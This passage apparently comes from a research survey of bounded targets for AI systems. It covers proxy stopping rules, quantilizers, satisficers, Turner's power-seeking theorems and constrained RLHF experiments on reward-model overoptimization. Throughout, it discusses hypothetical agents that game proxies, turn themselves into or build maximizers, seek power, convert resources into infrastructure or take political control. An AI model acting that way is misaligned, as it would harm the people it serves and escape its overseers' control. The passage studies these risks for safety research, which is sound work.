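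Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most *θ*. If the system is moving at an angle *φ* to the proxy's direction, it is moving at an angle of at most *φ* + *θ* to the direction of the true reward. The true reward can't fall as long as *φ* + *θ* is no more than 90 degrees. Nobody can observe the true reward directly, but *φ* is easy to work out, because the proxy gained per unit of change in behaviour is proportional to cos *φ*. This gives the stopping rule:

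stop when (proxy gained per unit of change in behaviour) < sin *θ* × (the fastest possible rate of gain)

If *θ* is 30 degrees, the system should stop once its rate of gain falls below half the fastest possible rate. With a better proxy, for which *θ* is 10 degrees, it can continue until its rate of gain falls to about 17% of the fastest possible rate. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the rate of gain declines steadily during training, no other stopping point along the way has a better worst case.

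The stopping rule was tested in small simulated environments such as grids and branching trees. Pushing the proxy too far lowered the true reward in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and the rule prevented the drop every time. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it halts as soon as any true reward within the angle *θ* of the proxy might start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

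The guarantee depends on *θ*. If the designers set it too low, the system may do as much damage in the worst case as one with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by having experts judge the true reward directly, which would be slow and costly but may be possible for some capabilities. For instance, a doctor can examine a sample of residents.

The stopping rule depends on how fast the proxy is still improving and how wrong it might be, whatever level people have reached. Stopping at a capability threshold depends only on that level, and a society sets the threshold by asking what people need. The amount of schooling children need does not depend on how reliable test scores are. The rule could therefore halt a system while many children are still below the threshold for education, or a threshold could keep a system working long after the rule would have halted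 it.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits the harm by restricting how unusual the system's choices can be. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. The designer starts with a trusted set of actions and a probability for each, such as the probability that a competent person would take it. The system ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping the trusted set's relative probabilities. It imitates the trusted set when *q* is 1 and becomes a maximizer over that set as *q* approaches zero.

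The bound on harm takes two lines to derive. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted set and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Restricting the choice to the top fraction *q* can raise an action's probability by a factor of at most 1/*q*:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm from action *a* that the proxy misses, and assume it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and summing over all the actions gives:

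expected harm under *Q* ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under *D*

Suppose the trusted set has 1,000 equally likely plans. One would kill 1,000 people, a harm the proxy does not measure, and the rest do no hidden harm. Picking a plan at random causes one death on average. If the deadly plan has the best proxy score, a maximizer will choose it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it has a 1% chance of choosing the deadly one and causes 10 deaths on average.

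The designer needs to know that hidden harm is small on average across the trusted set, but does not need to know the error's tail, which is an advantage over the earlier results. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out what else has to be true. A quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy if the proxy can miss harms but not benefits, and a weaker guarantee if the missed benefits have a known upper limit.

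But if the hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the trusted set has any guarantee. Large hidden benefits in some actions could cancel large hidden harms in others, making the trusted set look safe on average, and the quantilizer might then select only the harmful actions. This is a plausible worry for measures of capability. For example, a test score doesn't measure the friendships children make at school or the damage done by drilling them for the test.

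In Carey's experiments, quantilizers did better than systems trained to maximize the reward on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. They clearly beat plain imitation on only one, in which a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, and the guarantee didn't apply to that task. On the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

MIRI notes that repeated decisions are another weakness. If a system makes ten choices in a row, each from the top tenth, a particular sequence of ten can be up to ten billion times as likely as it was in the trusted set. This matters a great deal if the harm comes from the combination of choices, but not much if each choice does its own separate harm, since the factor of 10 then applies to each.

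The method also may not be worth using. Halving *q* doubles the bound on harm but adds only one bit of selection, equivalent to choosing the better half of the list. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this is a poor tradeoff, and that developers who want better results from an AI model would do better to train a larger one for longer.

Quantilizers do help work out the risk of a threshold, though. An agent that picks at random among the trusted plans scoring at least *m* is a quantilizer, with *q* equal to the share of trusted plans that reach *m*. If the pool in the table were the trusted set, a threshold of 1.05 would allow at most about 9 times the set's average hidden harm, and a threshold of 2 would allow at most about 730 times that average.

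Requiring several thresholds at once makes *q* shrink quickly. If half of the trusted plans reach any given threshold and the ten are independent, only one plan in 1,024 reaches them all, and the bound on harm is about a thousand times the trusted plans' average. In practice the thresholds would probably be correlated, which would make *q* larger, but Nussbaum's thresholds are also high. If the trusted plans are policies that governments have already tried, perhaps none of them would bring a whole country over all ten thresholds, in which case a quantilizer restricted to those plans couldn't meet the target.

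### Whether the threshold comes before the breaking point

In the table, a threshold of 0.5 or 1.05 is harmless, and a system that stops there avoids the losses that come with higher scores. A threshold of 5 is nearly useless, because plans that meet it are scarcely better than one picked at random. So a threshold protects people if it lies below the breaking point, the score at which raising the proxy further starts to lower the goal. A system trying to meet a higher threshold will keep optimizing past that point.

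Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Locating it requires knowing the distribution of the error, which is the proxy minus the goal. Designers use a proxy because they can't write the goal down mathematically, so they can't specify the error either. Maier and colleagues also think the bad case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because such a system can go wrong in many ways that its training objective doesn't constrain. They recommend stopping optimization early, with a safety margin, or restricting how capable the model can become.

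The argument about location seems right. Tests on ordinary plans are unlikely to reveal the tail, since a sample of a few thousand will probably miss an error that affects one plan in a million. The claim about the default case is weaker. The proofs cover particular families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, and the reward models that Kwa measured seemed to have light tails. Their remedy is also incomplete, because a designer who doesn't know where the breaking point is can't know how large a margin to leave.

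Even if nobody knows the point in advance, people may still be able to notice when the system reaches it. Inspectors could check the true condition of people affected by the plans the system chooses, since the large errors would be concentrated there, and halt the system if its measurements diverge from what they find. This is safe only if the damage is gradual and reversible, so it may work for literacy but not for a plan whose hidden flaw kills people.

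A designer can also favour thresholds that ordinary policies have often reached, because people have been able to check whether the measure still tracks what it should at that level. Many school systems have taught nearly all their pupils to read, so a literacy test is probably trustworthy up to a basic standard. People have much less experience with a target of all ten capabilities for everyone.

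Even a well-placed threshold doesn't limit how far a system goes past it. "At least *m*" permits every score above *m*, including the maximum. In the example from the table, the highest scorer among a million plans easily meets a threshold of 1.05, but its expected goal is only about 0.51. Random choice also overshoots when the errors follow a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive the expected score of a plan with goal *g* that passes a high cutoff:

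expected score = *m* + (*m* − *g*) / (*β* − 2)

A smaller *β* means a heavier tail. With the table's value of 3.5, a perfect plan that passes a cutoff of 10 has an expected score of 16. The overshoot grows in proportion to the cutoff, whereas with normal errors it would shrink as the cutoff rises.

A ceiling can raise the average goal by excluding plans that score highly mainly through error. Requiring a score between 1.05 and 1.2, for example, raises the average from 0.90 to 0.92. But a ceiling in the wrong place also excludes good plans. With a floor of 0.5, adding a ceiling of 1 lowers the average goal from 0.66 to 0.59. Without a ceiling, the outcome depends on which acceptable plan the agent picks, and a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option reaching a set level, has no reason to avoid the most extreme one.

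## Whether an agent that aims for enough will stop there

The main objection to bounded targets is that an agent told to reach a set level may act like a maximizer anyway. A satisficer has no reason to avoid extreme options, and it may have no reason to remain a satisficer. Maximizing might be an easy way to reach the level, or the agent might always be able to get closer to the level without ever reaching it.

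### Becoming a maximizer, or building one

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Stuart Armstrong, 2011) describes an agent that values every paperclip equally and aims for an expected number of at least 9. It reaches this target once it is 90% sure that it has made 10, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. The design is attractive because the agent then stops making paperclips and doesn't keep recounting the ones it has.

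Armstrong's worry is about how the agent gets to 9. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected number of paperclips, while a satisficer sometimes takes a different one. If *U* is the number of paperclips, then:

expected *U* with a maximizer at work ≥ expected *U* with a satisficer at work

A satisficer that has found a complicated plan for reaching its target can either carry out the plan as it is or become a maximizer and carry it out that way. The second option may be less work for an agent that can rewrite its own code. The satisficer's goal gives it no reason to avoid this, unless other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. Armstrong therefore concludes that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers have programmed very good rules against this move.

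A reader of the post gave an example in which the agent has to rewrite itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer, Sally would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer, she would refuse the 9 and get 10, so her expected total would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She can reach her target only by becoming a maximizer before the game begins.

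Sally's trouble comes partly from deciding one move at a time. If she could choose a whole strategy at the start, she would plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite anything. But she would still play exactly as a maximizer does, because 9 is the most anyone can expect from this game. With a target of 8.5, she could play either way.

The pressure to maximize depends on how close the target is to the best achievable result. Armstrong's title overstates the pressure on an agent with an easy target, which is indifferent to becoming a maximizer. But Nussbaum's thresholds are not easy to meet. If no country yet meets them all, an agent aiming for them would start well below them and might need to do nearly the best it could for a long time.

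Another reader thought the more realistic danger was a satisficer that builds a maximizer. Suppose an agent responsible for a town's health sets up a second system to recruit doctors and buy medicines, and tells it to get as many as possible. Once every resident is above the threshold, the first agent has met its goal and has no reason to switch off the second system, which has no reason to stop recruiting and buying.

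### Ten paperclips and a little more certainty

Armstrong's agent stops at 90% because its goal concerns only the expected number. Suppose an agent is instead told to make ten paperclips and to maximize its chance of success. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that this agent would never stop. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of his book, the agent will always see more value in becoming surer that there really are ten paperclips than in doing nothing. He calls one possible result infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal, harming people in the process.

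The same thing can happen with a purely intellectual goal, such as proving a mathematical conjecture, which is as finite as making ten paperclips. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, recalls a thought experiment by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky in which an AI turns the whole Earth into computing hardware to raise its chance of finding such a proof.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that something is wrong with the agent's ten paperclips, and that each round of checking and repair halves that chance. The first round adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, and the tenth adds about a hundredth of a point. Every round adds something, so an agent that tries only to maximize the chance of success will always do another.

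If the designers subtract a tenth of a point per round, the agent stops after six. This solves the problem, but the penalty has to represent something people lose when the agent uses up resources. A target made of thresholds alone includes no value for anything above them, so the designers would have to add that value separately.

They could instead let the agent stop at a fixed confidence, such as 90%. That answers Bostrom's argument, but Armstrong's applies again because the agent is then a satisficer that can use any means to reach the cutoff. Requiring it to keep its confidence above the cutoff in future makes the problem worse. As one reply to Armstrong pointed out, the agent could comply by blinding itself or turning itself off once it reached the cutoff, since no new evidence could then lower its estimate.

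### Power-seeking without maximizing

Both arguments describe what an agent might do. Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to prove something about what most agents would do, starting with maximizers in 2021. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as:

power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of (*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*))

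Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in *s* itself, *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and *γ* is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. A state has a lot of power if an agent in it could do well under many different goals. Shutdown has little power because the agent stays in one state forever.

Turner and colleagues proved that, in a range of environments, optimal behaviour under most reward functions keeps options open and avoids shutdown. They define "most" by taking a reward function, rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the resulting functions favour each choice.

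*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that do not maximize. In one example, from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left. If he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table shows what three kinds of agent do across the six possible orders. The middle row is a satisficer with a threshold of 5.

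| How the agent chooses | Orders that favour survival | Orders that favour death | Ties | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Picks at random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The average is the same in every row, even for agents that aim for less than the best, because two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to stay alive and none of the agents has a built-in bias for or against any outcome.

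In the general version, *A* and *B* are sets of outcomes, and a setting is whatever the designers can adjust, such as the agent's reward function. A way of making decisions is *n*-retargetable from *A* to *B* if every setting that makes the agent favour *A* has *n* rearrangements that make it favour *B*, with no rearrangement counted twice. So at least *n* times as many settings make the agent favour *B* as make it favour *A*.

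On the first move of the game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent can go down or take one of four other actions. If it takes the action with the highest reward, at least four times as many settings lead it to take one of the other four actions as lead it to go down. The theorem does not apply to an agent that goes down under every setting, because nobody can retarget it.

*B* normally stands for what an agent can bring about by first gaining power, which is usually a larger set. Turner predicts that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world, but the theorem does not prove this. Turner and Tadepalli say it is speculative to go from their result to real agents taking power from humans, and they note that a trained system's goal need not match its reward function.

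Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the 2021 result on several grounds, and most of his criticism applies to the extension too. One objection is that counting rearranged goals reveals little about the goal an agent actually has. He gives himself as an example, saying he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime. None of this makes him more likely to commit a crime, because his values come from his upbringing and moral sense rather than from chance.

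Thorstad also shows that a designer could use the counting argument in reverse. The designer would replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can move around counting sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most rearranged reward functions favour going there. Then either designers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would recognise that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what agents will pursue.

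This criticism seems right but limited. The theorems show that aiming for enough isn't a safeguard in itself, since a satisficer with a badly chosen goal can have as much use for power as a maximizer. But they don't show that an agent with a capability target would seek power over people, because nobody would choose that target by shuffling rewards.

The content of the target also matters. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent that aims to meet ten thresholds for each person is in a similar position, because Nussbaum's list includes control over one's political environment. If an AI took political power away from a town's residents, every one of them would fall below that threshold.

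A reader of Armstrong's post made a similar point in 2011, arguing that an agent with several targets cannot maximize one without risking the others. Someone replied that several targets reduce to one. If *U*₁ and *U*₂ must reach *N*₁ and *N*₂, the agent can work on the smaller of the two margins:

*U*₃ = min(*U*₁ − *N*₁, *U*₂ − *N*₂)

An agent can maximize that number like any other. But the first reader answered that the more things a target covers, the harder it is to meet all of them while ruining something it leaves out. A list of ten central capabilities probably has this advantage over a list of one or two, provided the measures track the capabilities.

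### When the minimum becomes a maximum

A human society could have the same difficulty. Widerquist (2010) argues in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* that a society that took sufficiency literally would never finish securing it and would have nothing left for anything else.

He divides sufficientarianism into two theses. The positive thesis is that people who are badly off should have some priority. The negative thesis is that a trivial benefit to people who already have enough should never come before a significant benefit to someone who doesn't, however many people are on each side. The philosopher Roger Crisp supports the negative thesis with a choice between relieving the pain of a small, badly off group and giving one chocolate each to a very large number of rich people. If the chocolates had any weight, enough of them would outweigh the pain. Crisp finds this unacceptable,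 so he gives the chocolates no weight.

Widerquist accepts that this sounds right for a single choice, but a society makes such choices constantly. He adds three empirical assumptions, for which he offers no data because he thinks them uncontroversial:

- Society can give every healthy person enough income.
- Society cannot bring everyone up to the threshold in health and safety, even if it spends everything it has, because there will always be rare diseases, accidents and crimes.
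- More spending on health and safety will always bring some more people up to the threshold.

Lowering the speed limit by one mile per hour would slightly inconvenience many drivers who have enough, and it would save a few people from death or serious injury. If some people lose their livelihood because of the slower traffic, the government can compensate them with money, but it cannot compensate the dead. The negative thesis therefore requires this reduction and every further one until the roads are completely safe, there are no cars left, or the economic damage pushes more people below the threshold than the safer roads save.

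By the same reasoning, society has to close the chocolate industry unless someone finds a way to transport cocoa without any risk of accidents. Everything that people would consume above the threshold eventually goes towards ever harder cases below it, so the social minimum becomes the most that anyone can have.

Widerquist considers letting sufficiency cover only income, but he can't see why poverty should count and illness should not. He also considers adding a second, higher threshold, above which benefits have no weight. That threshold becomes the maximum, and between the two thresholds, small benefits to many people can again outweigh a large benefit to someone at the bottom. He concludes that benefits above the threshold need at least a little weight.

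Nussbaum can avoid most of this because she takes no general position on what happens above the thresholds, and so does not endorse the negative thesis. An AI whose whole target consisted of her thresholds would still face it, because its designers would have built in the negative thesis, perhaps without noticing, by leaving everything else out of the target.

Under her list, the speed limit would stop falling somewhat earlier than Widerquist supposes, because the list also includes free movement, recreation and access to work, and a government cannot make up for their loss with money. But the list protects only a minimum of each, so a pleasant drive to the coast still counts for nothing if giving it up would save one person from injury.

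### Security and the open future

Widerquist's society has trouble bringing everyone up to the minimum even at a single time. Capability security also requires that people can count on keeping what they have in the future. De-Shalit and Wolff (2013) explain in *On Fertile Functionings* that the idea began as "secure functionings" in their earlier book *Disadvantage*, and that Nussbaum renamed it. In their work with new immigrants in Britain and Israel, they found that security about the future strongly affected whether people could use and enjoy their other capabilities.

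Nussbaum treats security as objective. A government that tricks people into feeling safe has not made them secure. Security depends on how well each capability is protected from the market and from power politics. A constitution that is hard to amend can help, but only if people have access to the courts and good reason to trust the judges.

This makes the target much less bounded. In the town of a thousand people, a 99% chance that everyone has enough today requires a risk of about one in a million for each capability level. A 99% chance of keeping every level high enough for fifty years requires a yearly risk of about one in fifty million for each. Doubling the population or the number of years halves the permitted risk. If the target has no end date, any constant risk, however small, eventually leads to a failure, so the agent would have to keep reducing the risk forever.

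The task of meeting a single threshold can therefore grow even though the threshold's level stays fixed. Births and new arrivals add people to protect, and keeping them secure adds years over which to protect them. These additions multiply, because each extra person needs protection in each extra year. For any given group and period, the agent can also always seek more certainty that the threshold will be met.

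A designer can limit all of them by naming the people, the period and the confidence required. The period is the hardest to justify, because a guarantee that ends on a known date is not very secure. A rolling period might be a reasonable compromise. An agent that always had to secure the next ten years would never finish for good, but it would have a finite amount to do in any one year.

Requiring security also makes power more useful to the agent. An agent that has to protect people from markets and politics could do so more reliably if it controlled them. But residents whose health care depended on an all-powerful AI would be as insecure as Nussbaum's Vasanti was while she lived on her brothers' loan, however well the AI treated them. An AI takeover would therefore fail to meet a target that includes security in Nussbaum's full sense. A crude measure that recorded only whether people kept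 their health care would not detect this failure.

### A ceiling as well as a floor

One way to stop an agent from overshooting is to give it an upper limit. A participant in the 2011 discussion suggested a satisficer that scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent has a reason not to become a maximizer, because a maximizer would push the number above 11. Armstrong replied that such an agent was just a maximizer with a bounded utility function. The LessWrong index *Satisficer* lists several more posts he wrote on satisficers in 2015, including *Defining a limited satisficer* and *Creating a satisficer*.

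His reply conflates two designs that behave differently. The suggested score depends on the *expected* number of paperclips, so a coin toss between 0 and 20, with an expected number of 10, scores 1. An ordinary utility function that gave 1 to any outcome between 8 and 11 would score the same toss at 0, since neither 0 nor 20 is in that range.

An agent with the ordinary utility function tries to make it as likely as possible that the number is in the range, so Bostrom's argument applies to it. An agent with a range for the expected number gains nothing from extra certainty, but it will accept wild gambles. One reader noted that Armstrong's original satisficer would accept a 10^−100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is 10, which is also below a ceiling of 11.

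Ceilings raise a further problem when the target concerns people. An agent told to keep the number of paperclips between 8 and 11 has a reason to destroy some if it finds 15. An agent told to keep residents' health scores between 5 and 6 would have a reason to make anyone above 6 less healthy. When the target is people's capabilities, any ceiling should probably apply to the agent's own spending or influence, and people should be free to go as far above the thresholds as they can.

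### Aspirations passed from state to state

The most developed reply is an algorithm that never maximizes the measures in its target. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that aims to bring the expected totals of several measures into an acceptable region, called the aspiration set. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, supervised the project on non-maximizing agents that produced the paper.

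In one of their examples, an agent goes shopping for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of oranges and apples, at no more than one euro each. If it buys *o* oranges and *a* apples for a total of *c* euros, the aspiration set is every combination with *o* and *a* at least 0, *o* + *a* = 10 and *c* ≤ 10. The designer builds any acceptable trade-offs into the set, so the agent never has to combine the measures into a single score. A similar set could contain an acceptable range for each of the ten capabilities.

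Before it acts, the agent needs some preparation:

1. The designer supplies a model of the world, with a finite number of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each possible next state. The agent must never be able to return to a state it has left.
2. For every step, the model gives the change in each measure. Adding up the changes gives the totals.
3. The algorithm looks for a few reference policies, one more than the number of measures. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in each state. The expected totals of the reference policies form the corners of a shape, which is a triangle if there are two measures. By mixing the policies at random, the agent can achieve any expected totals inside the shape, so the shape has to overlap the aspiration set.

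From then on, the agent repeats the same steps in each state:

1. It picks one candidate action freely, from all those available. For each corner of the shape, it also picks a candidate that leads towards that corner.
2. For each candidate, it moves a copy of the current aspiration set, shrinking it if necessary, until the copy fits within what the reference policies could still achieve after that action.
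3. It chooses probabilities for the candidates so that the weighted average of the copies lies inside the current aspiration set. Among the probabilities that work, it takes those that make the free candidate as likely as possible.
4. It draws an action at random with these probabilities, carries it out, and keeps that action's copy as its new aspiration.
5. When it sees which state it has reached, it moves and shrinks the aspiration again to fit what is achievable from there.

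Suppose the only measure is Ana's final health level, and the aspiration is an expected level between 5 and 6. The free candidate can lead to any level from 0 to 4, and another action to any level from 7 to 10. The agent moves the aspiration down to 3–4 for the first action and up to 7–8 for the second. It then chooses between the actions with equal probability, because the two ranges average to 5–6.

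The algorithm has done what the designer asked, but half the time Ana will end up at 3–4, below her threshold of 5, and the other half at 7–8. Dima and colleagues suggest making the agent favour actions that keep the variance of the total low, which would help here.

They also describe a version that suits thresholds better. The measure can be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is the event's probability. The designer can then require each desirable event to have a probability of at least *α* and each undesirable event a probability of at most *β*. If Ana must reach level 5 with a probability of at least 95%, the coin toss is no longer acceptable. But the agent may still take the free action up to 5% of the time, and it will take it the full 5% because it makes that action as likely as it can, even though the other action was certain to work.

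This version needs no ceiling on Ana's health, and the agent doesn't have to raise the probability above 95%. It also avoids part of Armstrong's problem. At the start, any probability from 95% to 100% is acceptable, as for a satisficer. But as the agent acts and narrows its aspiration range, the top of the range can fall below the highest achievable probability, so maximizing is no longer acceptable in some later states.

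### Using the remaining freedom

Usually only one policy, or a few equivalent ones, will maximize a quantity, while many policies will bring it into a range. Dima and colleagues use this freedom to make the agent safer by changing how it chooses among those policies.

One of their criteria is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world from a given state if it malfunctioned or wanted to. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about. An agent that tries to keep this potential low will prefer a state with eight possible futures to one with a thousand. This is the opposite of the tendency in Turner's theorems, where agents move towards states that keep more options open.

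However, the criterion could conflict with a capability target. The formula also counts unpredictability that comes from the agent's environment, which includes people. Residents with many real choices are harder to predict than residents with few, so an agent that kept disorder low could end up favouring actions that reduced people's choices.

Another criterion is how far the agent's behaviour departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar work. Its appeal is similar to that of a quantilizer's trusted set. Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimizing any of these criteria, since that would reintroduce optimization. Their agent draws its candidates at random and only makes the safer ones more likely. They consider the randomness itself useful, because a random choice among adequate actions is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

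### What the guarantee covers

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals will lie in the aspiration set if the model of the world is correct and the reference policies can reach the set. The proof covers any way of picking the candidates, so a designer can add or change safety criteria without losing the guarantee. Dima and colleagues also prove limits on the computing time for each step.

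Those limits matter for a capability target because it may involve many measures. If the aspiration has the simplest shape, the time per step grows with at most the fourth power of the number of measures. Going from ten averages for the whole town to ten separate measures for each of a thousand residents could multiply the time by a trillion. Setting a separate range for each measure makes the shape a box, which is more complicated. The box has 1,024 corners for Ana's ten capabilities and over a million for Ana and Ben together. Averages would take much less computation, but Nussbaum rejects them because they can hide people who fall below a threshold.

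Dima and colleagues have not proved how long it takes to find the reference policies. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of measures from one to eight, in small artificial worlds with ten time steps. On average, the search took fewer than 2*d* + 1 attempts for *d* measures, and they conjecture that the number of attempts also grows in proportion to *d* in other well-behaved worlds. They report promising early results for agents that learn by trial and error, but only with a single measure.

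The safety criteria are heuristics, and there is no proof that they prevent harm or make an agent less inclined to seek power. The guarantee also depends entirely on the model. If the model wrongly predicts that a clinic will raise Ana's health, the agent will meet its aspiration according to the model while she stays ill.

The algorithm also does not rule out delegation. If the model predicts that building a maximizer would bring the totals into the acceptable region, building one is an acceptable action, and only the safety criteria could make the agent less likely to choose it.

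## Experiments with language models given thresholds and target ranges

Dima and colleagues tested their aspiration-based agents in small artificial worlds. Other researchers have given thresholds and target ranges to language models. In some of these experiments, an algorithm enforces the threshold during training or while the model writes its answer. In others, the researchers only instruct the model to keep a quantity near a target.

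### Stopping where the measure fails

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that training a language model to score higher and higher on a reward model eventually makes its answers worse by a more reliable standard. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried to stop at the score where the answers begin to get worse, which they call the proxy point.

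The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supply the next line of an everyday conversation. One score measured how closely the line matched the wording of the real one, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers treated an average of several other automatic measures of the text's quality and variety as the ground truth.

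When Moskovitz and colleagues trained the model on either score alone, the measure they used as a stand-in for true quality rose at first and then fell. The best stopping point for one score depended on the other, because the two were correlated. They therefore fitted a surface to the results of ten training runs and used the two scores at its highest point as thresholds. This would be much harder with ten scores. Testing every combination of five levels per score takes 25 runs for two scores and nearly ten million for ten, though fitting a surface would take fewer.

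They then compared several ways of using the thresholds. The two that worked best aimed to keep the model as close as possible to its original behaviour, provided that it reached the thresholds. This is close to a bounded target, because an algorithm increased the weight on a score while the score was too low and reduced the weight once the score was high enough.

Both methods beat ordinary training, which maximizes a weighted sum of the scores and limits how far the model can move from the original. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained one of the thresholded methods and the ordinary method for three times as long as planned, the thresholded method's results were more stable. This is the most direct experimental evidence that a bounded target can hold up better under extra optimization, but it comes from one small model, one dataset and two scores.

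The two successful methods differed only in whether they required each score to be *at least* its threshold or *exactly* at it. The exact version did slightly better by the end of training. Moskovitz and colleagues think this may be because the intent score kept rising past its threshold in the "at least" version. So a system given a minimum can overshoot it in practice as well as in theory. But the exact version lowers scores that rise above their thresholds, which makes it unsuitable for a measure of someone's health.

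The results also depended on where the thresholds were set. With thresholds 10% lower, the model improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower quality. With thresholds 10% higher, training pushed the scores past the point where they were useful, which reduced quality. There is no reason to expect a capability threshold to fall within 10% of the point where a test or a clinic record stops being informative.

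Moskovitz and colleagues needed their stand-in for the truth to find that point, and they count this as a weakness of the method. They suggest that developers with enough money could pause training occasionally to ask human evaluators. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends that chatbot developers in general check the final system against human judgments not used in training.

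*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method with a learned reward model in place of the original rule-based scores. Much other work on constrained training instead uses thresholds to set minimum levels for secondary measures while maximizing a primary one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) takes this approach and also addresses a gap that Moskovitz and colleagues had pointed out. The theory behind their algorithm covers the average of the models produced during training, but not the final model, which is the one people would use.

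### Maximizing one measure with a floor under the others

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the same design while a model is generating text, without retraining it. Its method, SITAlign, draws on the economist Herbert Simon's argument that people often look for an acceptable option rather than the best one.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, SITAlign chooses the probabilities *π* of the possible next tokens by solving this problem:

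maximize E[*Q*₁] − *β*₁ × KL(*π*, *π*₀)

subject to E[*Q*₂] ≥ *β*₂, …, E[*Q*ₙ] ≥ *β*ₙ

*Q*₁ is the finished response's expected score on the primary measure, such as helpfulness, and E stands for the expected value. KL measures how far the new probabilities are from those of the original model, *π*₀, and *β*₁ sets the penalty for that distance. *Q*₂ to *Q*ₙ are the expected scores on the secondary measures, such as harmlessness, and *β*₂ to *β*ₙ are their thresholds.

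*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* describes a pilot study to find a sufficient level of harmlessness. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, wrote 20 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 then judged whether each response was harmless, and it judged over 90% of those that scored at least −12 to be harmless. From this, the paper concludes that reaching such a threshold is sufficient and maximizing the score is unnecessary.

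The pilot supports a reasonable argument for having a threshold, but almost one in ten responses above it could still be harmful. Nothing in the pilot pushed the model towards a score of −12, so the share of harmless responses above the threshold could be lower once an optimizer selects for the score.

In the main test, SITAlign maximized helpfulness with a threshold on harmlessness. GPT-4 compared its responses with those of a baseline model, and the win-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the new response was at least as good. SITAlign beat a rival method, which maximizes a weighted combination of the two scores, by 22.3% on the win-tie rate for helpfulness. The rival scored higher on harmlessness, but SITAlign still met the required win-tie rate of 50%. With a threshold on humour instead, the gain in helpfulness was about 10%. SITAlign also did better in a third test, which maximized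 the quality of summaries with a threshold on their faithfulness to the source.

One example shows how extra harmlessness can make a response worse. A prompt asked what tools someone would need to dismember a body. A model steered only towards harmlessness gave a safe but incoherent reply, "I don't know. NO! NO! Why?" SITAlign's reply was safe and coherent. It also refused to help, but suggested asking a funeral director about legal ways to deal with human remains.

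The rival's weights produced more harmlessness than the threshold required, and other weights might have produced a balance much like SITAlign's, so these results do not show that thresholds are better than weighted sums in general. Thresholds do have the advantage of being easier to choose. A designer can read responses at different scores and decide which are acceptable, but it is much harder to work out from responses how many units of helpfulness a unit of harmlessness is worth.

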